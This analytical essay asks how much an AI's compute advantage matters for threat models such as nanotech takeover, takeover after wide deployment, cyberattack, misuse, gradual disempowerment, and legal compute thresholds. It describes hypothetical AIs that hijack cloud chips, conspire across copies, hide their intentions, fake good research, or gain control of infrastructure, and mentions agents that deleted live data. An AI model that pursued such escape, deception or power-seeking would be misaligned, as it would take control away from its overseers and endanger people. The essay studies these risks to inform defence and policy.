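If both sides have AI, the relevant comparison is between the attacker's chips and the defenders' chips, rather than between chips and human brains. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The companies that build the leading models use much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the compute in operation at about 10 to 15 per cent, and reports that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half.

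If a hostile AI had taken over every chip OpenAI was using at that time, the rest of the world would still have had between six and nine times as many. On these figures, a single rogue developer or model would have had less compute than its opponents. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their computing from other companies, so the owners of the buildings could in principle cut the power.

The rest of the world may not keep its lead in compute. Epoch gives the example of two leading developers that start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 per cent within five. Most of the remaining chips also do other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media, and their owners would need time to switch them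 to defence.

Better algorithms could also outweigh a shortage of chips. A developer with an eighth of the world's compute and algorithms ten times as efficient as everybody else's would have about 1.4 times the effective compute of its rivals combined. At the rate of progress that *Meek Models* assumes, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of a little over two years. If AI greatly speeds up research inside one company, that company could gain the same advantage in much less time.

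Owning compute doesn't guarantee control of it. An AI that has broken into a cloud company's systems could run on chips that belong to its opponents. A popular model already runs on many companies' chips, because customers use it there. If that model turned hostile, the defenders might own most of the world's compute while much of it ran the attacker.

### Assistants that fail or change sides

An AI-assisted defence works only if the assistants are competent, honest and different enough from the attacker. Copies of one model share weaknesses, and if the attacker and the assistants came from the same training process, they might also share hidden aims. Using models from several developers would give defenders some protection, though these models may have learned from much the same data.

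*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* expresses doubt that people can safely use AI to solve the problem of making AI safe. It argues that this could go wrong without a superintelligence finding some brilliant escape. People would struggle to distinguish good research from research that an AI had learned to make look good. When the AI failed, its developers would keep making it cleverer and giving it more tools, even as it looked more able to escape. This weakens Barak and Edelman's point about checking, because it is much harder to tell whether advice about an enemy's intentions is honest than to verify a finished proof or run a program's tests.

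Karnofsky thinks a hostile population of AIs comparable in size to humanity, with similar skills, would threaten civilisation even if none of them were a genius. A population of several hundred million copies follows if a human-level model takes 10^30 operations to train over a year and 10^14 operations a second to run. He imagines that the copies could earn or steal money, recruit people through promises or blackmail, and set up a base of computers that the authorities couldn't easily reach.

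Real numbers are smaller so far, but they are growing quickly. Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI in late 2025 was 7 million digital workers, counting only work that its models could already do. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year and each task kept using the same amount, the number would reach about 450 million in three years. In this argument, compute gives AI an advantage in numbers rather than in skill.

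But the defenders could have hundreds of millions of AI workers too. Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous if nearly all the AIs act together against people, since the defenders' AIs would then join the attackers. If the AIs divide roughly as their owners intend, the two populations largely offset each other, and the defenders still have the armies, factories and power stations. A large conspiracy would also be hard to hide, because a single copy that reported it could expose the others. Cortés made use of Tlaxcala's own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and people might be able to exploit similar quarrels between models from rival companies, though perhaps not between copies of one model.

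## Which threat models depend on the compute ratio

An AI that has to seize control of defended armies and power stations needs a much larger advantage than one that people have already put in charge of them. Weak returns to compute therefore make threat models far less likely when the AI has to gain most of its power by outthinking people, but hardly affect those in which people hand it that power.

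In the illustrative figures for the five premises, a 10,000-fold compute advantage produced a little over three times the results. Only some accounts of how AI could do great harm still work with a threefold advantage.

| Threat model | What compute must become | Premise that matters most | What to measure instead of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeover with new technology | An invention that works before anyone can react | Results | Time needed to build and test prototypes |
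| Takeover after wide deployment | Control of systems that AI already runs | Power | What AI can operate without human approval or upkeep |
| Cyberattack on critical systems | Access that causes lasting disruption | Results | Time defenders need to repair weaknesses and restore service |
| Catastrophic misuse | The help that a malicious person lacks | Performance, near a threshold | How much AI raises people's success rates |
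| Loss of human influence | Labour that is a better bargain than people | Performance, up to about human level | Share of income and decisions passing to AI |

### Rapid takeover with new technology

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a decisive invention is nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues from biology that tiny self-copying factories are physically possible. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Engineers might improve on these natural factories because they can make several changes at once, while evolution needs each small change to be useful. They can also choose stronger materials than the proteins evolution mostly builds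 with, which weak forces hold in shape. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler analysed machines that would put individual atoms in place. He calculated, with deliberate caution, that factories of this kind could double in number every hour.

A self-replicating factory weighing 10^-15 kilograms would need about 90 doublings to become a billion tonnes of factories. That would take less than four days at one doubling an hour, or three months at one a day, if energy and materials lasted. Once somebody built a working factory, very little could stop it, so the threat depends on how long it takes to make the first one.

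Yudkowsky and Soares rely on speed of thought here more than anywhere else. On timing, If Anyone Builds It refers readers to the claim that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people. It describes the engineering as mostly "a cognitive challenge" and suggests that the testing wouldn't take very long. An AI with a lead of a few months could then destroy all its competitors.

titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) describes what happened when people tried to build such machines. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers set out to assemble diamond structures by pressing molecules into place with a fine tip. They hoped to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Nearly all of their published work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tip containing germanium had to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and it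 failed four times out of five. A later simulation had it succeed every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Exact quantum calculations are too difficult at this scale, so only an experiment could settle the matter. The one experimental team, at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few poor images of its surface and switched to silicon.

titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, nanofactories would take at least 60 years, if they were possible at all. An AI that made the whole project 10,000 times faster would finish 60 years of work in about two days. With a threefold speed-up it would take 20 years, and its rivals would have plenty of time to notice, catch up or sabotage the project.

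One commenter thought titotal should have asked whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology in a few years, and put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at roughly 50 per cent. titotal replied that experiments would slow them down. If the AIs relied on people in laboratories, the work would go at a human pace, and to work without people, they would first need people to build an automated laboratory. The commenter thought this might take only a year or two for superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants". But an AI that a whole nation obeys already has much of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give it.

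If Anyone Builds It suggests several ways an AI could run fewer experiments or run them faster. Instead of ordering many drugs separately, it could order one bacterium that makes them all. It might also design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that it could run experiments without waiting for people. These shortcuts could save a lot of time, but someone would have to get the bacterium working first. The book also gives the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing bottlenecks. The project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, which is only about 15 per cent faster, although better methods let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years.

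Proteins may offer a quicker route than diamond. Drexler proposed in 1981 that designing proteins would lead to more general molecular machinery, and AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies* argues that AI has reopened this path. Progress would appear in laboratories before it appeared in anyone's stock of chips. The signs would be molecular machines that can build other machines, and automated laboratories that complete many rounds of experiments without human help.

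Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if nanotechnology were impossible. The takeover story in their book deliberately leaves it out.

### Takeover after wide deployment

An AI doesn't need to invent weapons if people have already given it control of existing ones. RAND, an American research organisation, has considered a scenario where AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Compute matters here mainly because it determines how many copies of the AI can run, as in Karnofsky's argument that ordinary AIs could win by force of numbers. An AI no cleverer than a competent official could be dangerous if its copies held enough posts and acted together.

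This threat model depends mostly on the Power premise, and the main obstacle is the AI's dependence on physical infrastructure. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI needs a constant supply of electricity, which people can survive without. Unless it has its own robots or nanotechnology, it also depends on data centres that people can bomb, sabotage or switch off. Robots are still too few and too limited to replace human maintenance workers, so an AI that got rid of those workers today would soon stop running.

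A patient AI could wait for that to change. Thinking faster would help it little in the meantime, because companies and governments would be building and connecting the robots for their own reasons. Defenders could keep manual controls, require human approval for the use of weapons, and avoid running everything on one developer's models. To judge the danger, they would need to know how long power stations and data centres could operate without people, and how many separately trained models would have to conspire. A threefold advantage could be more than enough if the facilities could run indefinitely and a single model could act alone.

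### Cyberattack on critical systems

Compute probably matters more in cyberattack than in the other threat models, because attackers can make many attempts with little effort and quickly see which ones worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI increases the threat by reducing the time, money and expertise an attacker needs, from studying the target to writing the attack. Vulnerability and consequence depend mostly on the defenders.

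Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch after a software vulnerability becomes public. An attacker who needs 10 days to write a working attack has 20 days to use it. An attacker whose AI writes it in an hour has almost 30 days, so writing the attack 240 times faster makes the window only about 1.5 times as long. If the hospital installs patches within 10 days, the first attacker has no time to use the attack, while the one with the AI has almost 10 days. If only the attacker knows about the vulnerability, the hospital has no patch to install, and the AI's ability to find such vulnerabilities matters more than its speed in exploiting known ones.

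Damage also depends on what happens after the attacker gets in. A thief only needs to copy files, but somebody who wants to keep a city without water has to stop engineers from disconnecting the computers and opening the valves by hand. More useful measures than the compute ratio would therefore be how fast organisations install security updates, how many of their control systems can be reached from the internet, and how long they take to restore service manually.

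### Catastrophic misuse

A person who already wants to cause mass death may lack only some knowledge or skill. An AI could help that person without having to defeat anybody, and a small amount of help may be enough if it gets them past the step where they would have failed.

Suppose a project has five difficult steps, and a novice has a small, independent chance of succeeding at each. In the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. If AI helped that much with every step, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. But the trial's plausible range for that figure was 0.7 to 2.6, so the chance of completing the project could fall by more than 80 per cent or rise more than a hundredfold. Better trials would narrow that range, but a more exact count of the model's FLOP would not.

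Extinction is a much harder goal than mass killing. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tried to work out what it would physically take. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They considered three routes:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
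- A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Several hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could, if an AI managed to have them produced without being stopped.

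The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people's help while hiding its intentions, and keep operating after society collapsed. Thinking could help with the last three, but having a given amount of compute doesn't guarantee any of the four.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control of the world would need no special technology and would be in no hurry. In past genocides, people who held power killed great numbers with simple means. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the RAND study reassuring about takeover. But it assumes that the AI is already in control, so the chance of extinction then depends mostly on the chance that humans lose control. The RAND study isn't very reassuring about misuse either, since a disease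 that left 800,000 survivors would have killed more than eight billion people.

Defences against misuse include safeguards in the models, limits on access to dangerous materials, and early detection of disease. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, all of which would help whether or not AI was involved. RAND has also published an index of the risk that particular AI biology tools could help people make weapons. The index comes much closer to measuring the danger than training compute does.

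### Loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize it. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need employees and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

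If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to please its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and barely tax their people. Competition makes the shift to AI hard to stop, because a company or army that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone with money from AI, people rely on it for income but have less influence over it, because it no longer needs their taxes.

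This threat model hardly depends on the compute ratio. Suppose a clerk costs a company $200 a day and an AI can do the same work equally well for $190. The company has a reason to replace the clerk even if the AI works no faster than a person. An AI three times as productive gives it a much stronger reason, and one 10,000 times as productive would lead to the same decision. Compute still affects the price and supply of AI labour. But once AI is good enough for the job, weak returns to further thinking do little to protect workers. Tasks that AI can't do protect them more, because the people who do those tasks keep their bargaining power.

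People who control AI could also use it to take power for themselves. Even dictators need soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could replace many of them. A leader planning a coup would need enough obedient machines to replace the people who might refuse, and might get them through an ordinary government contract. This threat depends on how compute is divided between groups of people rather than on the ratio of AI compute to human brains. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that such a leader would have to trust the AI, with few people able to keep it in check, which would make it easy for a hostile AI to take power for itself.

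Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios like this one leave out people's resistance, so they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Resistance may also start early, because people act on what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, fear of future AI could cause a political conflict long before the AI exists. Local opposition has already stopped some data centres from being built, which fits this account.

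Kulveit and colleagues could reply that protest is a weaker threat to a government that no longer needs the protesters' work or taxes and can use AI to predict unrest. Each argument may be right at a different time, in which case resistance is much more likely to succeed while people are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process by measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends unsupervised.

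### Capability and power

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change its environment). They want safety policy to concentrate on preventing greater capability from turning into greater power. A compute ratio is at best evidence of capability, and power also depends on the money, equipment and authority that people let an AI use.

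Narayanan restated the argument in a conference talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Technology affects the economy in four stages: researchers develop methods, companies turn them into products, the first users adopt them, and whole organisations adapt. The last stage takes decades, as when factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electricity. Narayanan doesn't expect any laboratory breakthrough to suddenly put everyone out of work. His team also found that over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically while their reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. He thinks an agent can currently have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and working without a person.

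He doesn't assume that people will automatically stay in control. In his view, a world where AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for democracy, even if the AI did exactly what its designers intended. He expects preventing it to take hard political work.

But organisations can grant access much faster than they can adapt. Factories took 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, but an owner could install a motor much sooner. A company can give an AI agent its passwords in an afternoon, even if it takes decades to learn how to use agents well. Narayanan mentions companies that rushed to automate their work and agents that deleted live data, so some firms evidently granted access before the agents were reliable enough. OpenAI's research agents already put in more hours than its human researchers. And in this year's security tests, a configuration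 error let models reach real companies' systems without anyone deciding to grant them access.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability isn't power, but if AI's economic benefits arrive slowly, that is only weak evidence that AI will gain power slowly. An agent with access to a bank's payment system may be too unreliable to be much use to the bank and still be able to do it a great deal of harm.

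### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws nevertheless use compute to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four kinds of risk covered by the EU's code of practice for such models: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

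These thresholds can be sensible even though compute is a poor measure of danger. A health service might invite everybody over 50 for a cancer test because age is easy to check and a fairly good guide to whom to test, though it can't show who has cancer. Similarly, developers can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and among models of the same kind, more compute usually brings greater ability.

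A threshold also exempts small developers. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, and reaching 10^26 would cost $140 million. A developer who can afford that can probably afford some safety tests, and if the tests show the model is harmless, society has lost little.

The filter becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. *Meek Models* assumes that each operation becomes 2.8 times as effective every year. At that rate, a developer today needs less than a tenth of the compute that the same performance required in 2024, when the EU adopted its law. A fixed threshold also misses gains from better post-training and from running a trained model for longer on each problem. Specialised models may need a much lower limit. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set its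 general threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The European law partly addresses these problems. A developer can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model after considering its abilities and how many people and businesses use it. The number of users helps indicate access to the model, but not what users let it do. A regulator worried about the loss of human influence would learn more by asking a bank or police force which decisions its AI can make without approval than by asking the developer how many operations training took.
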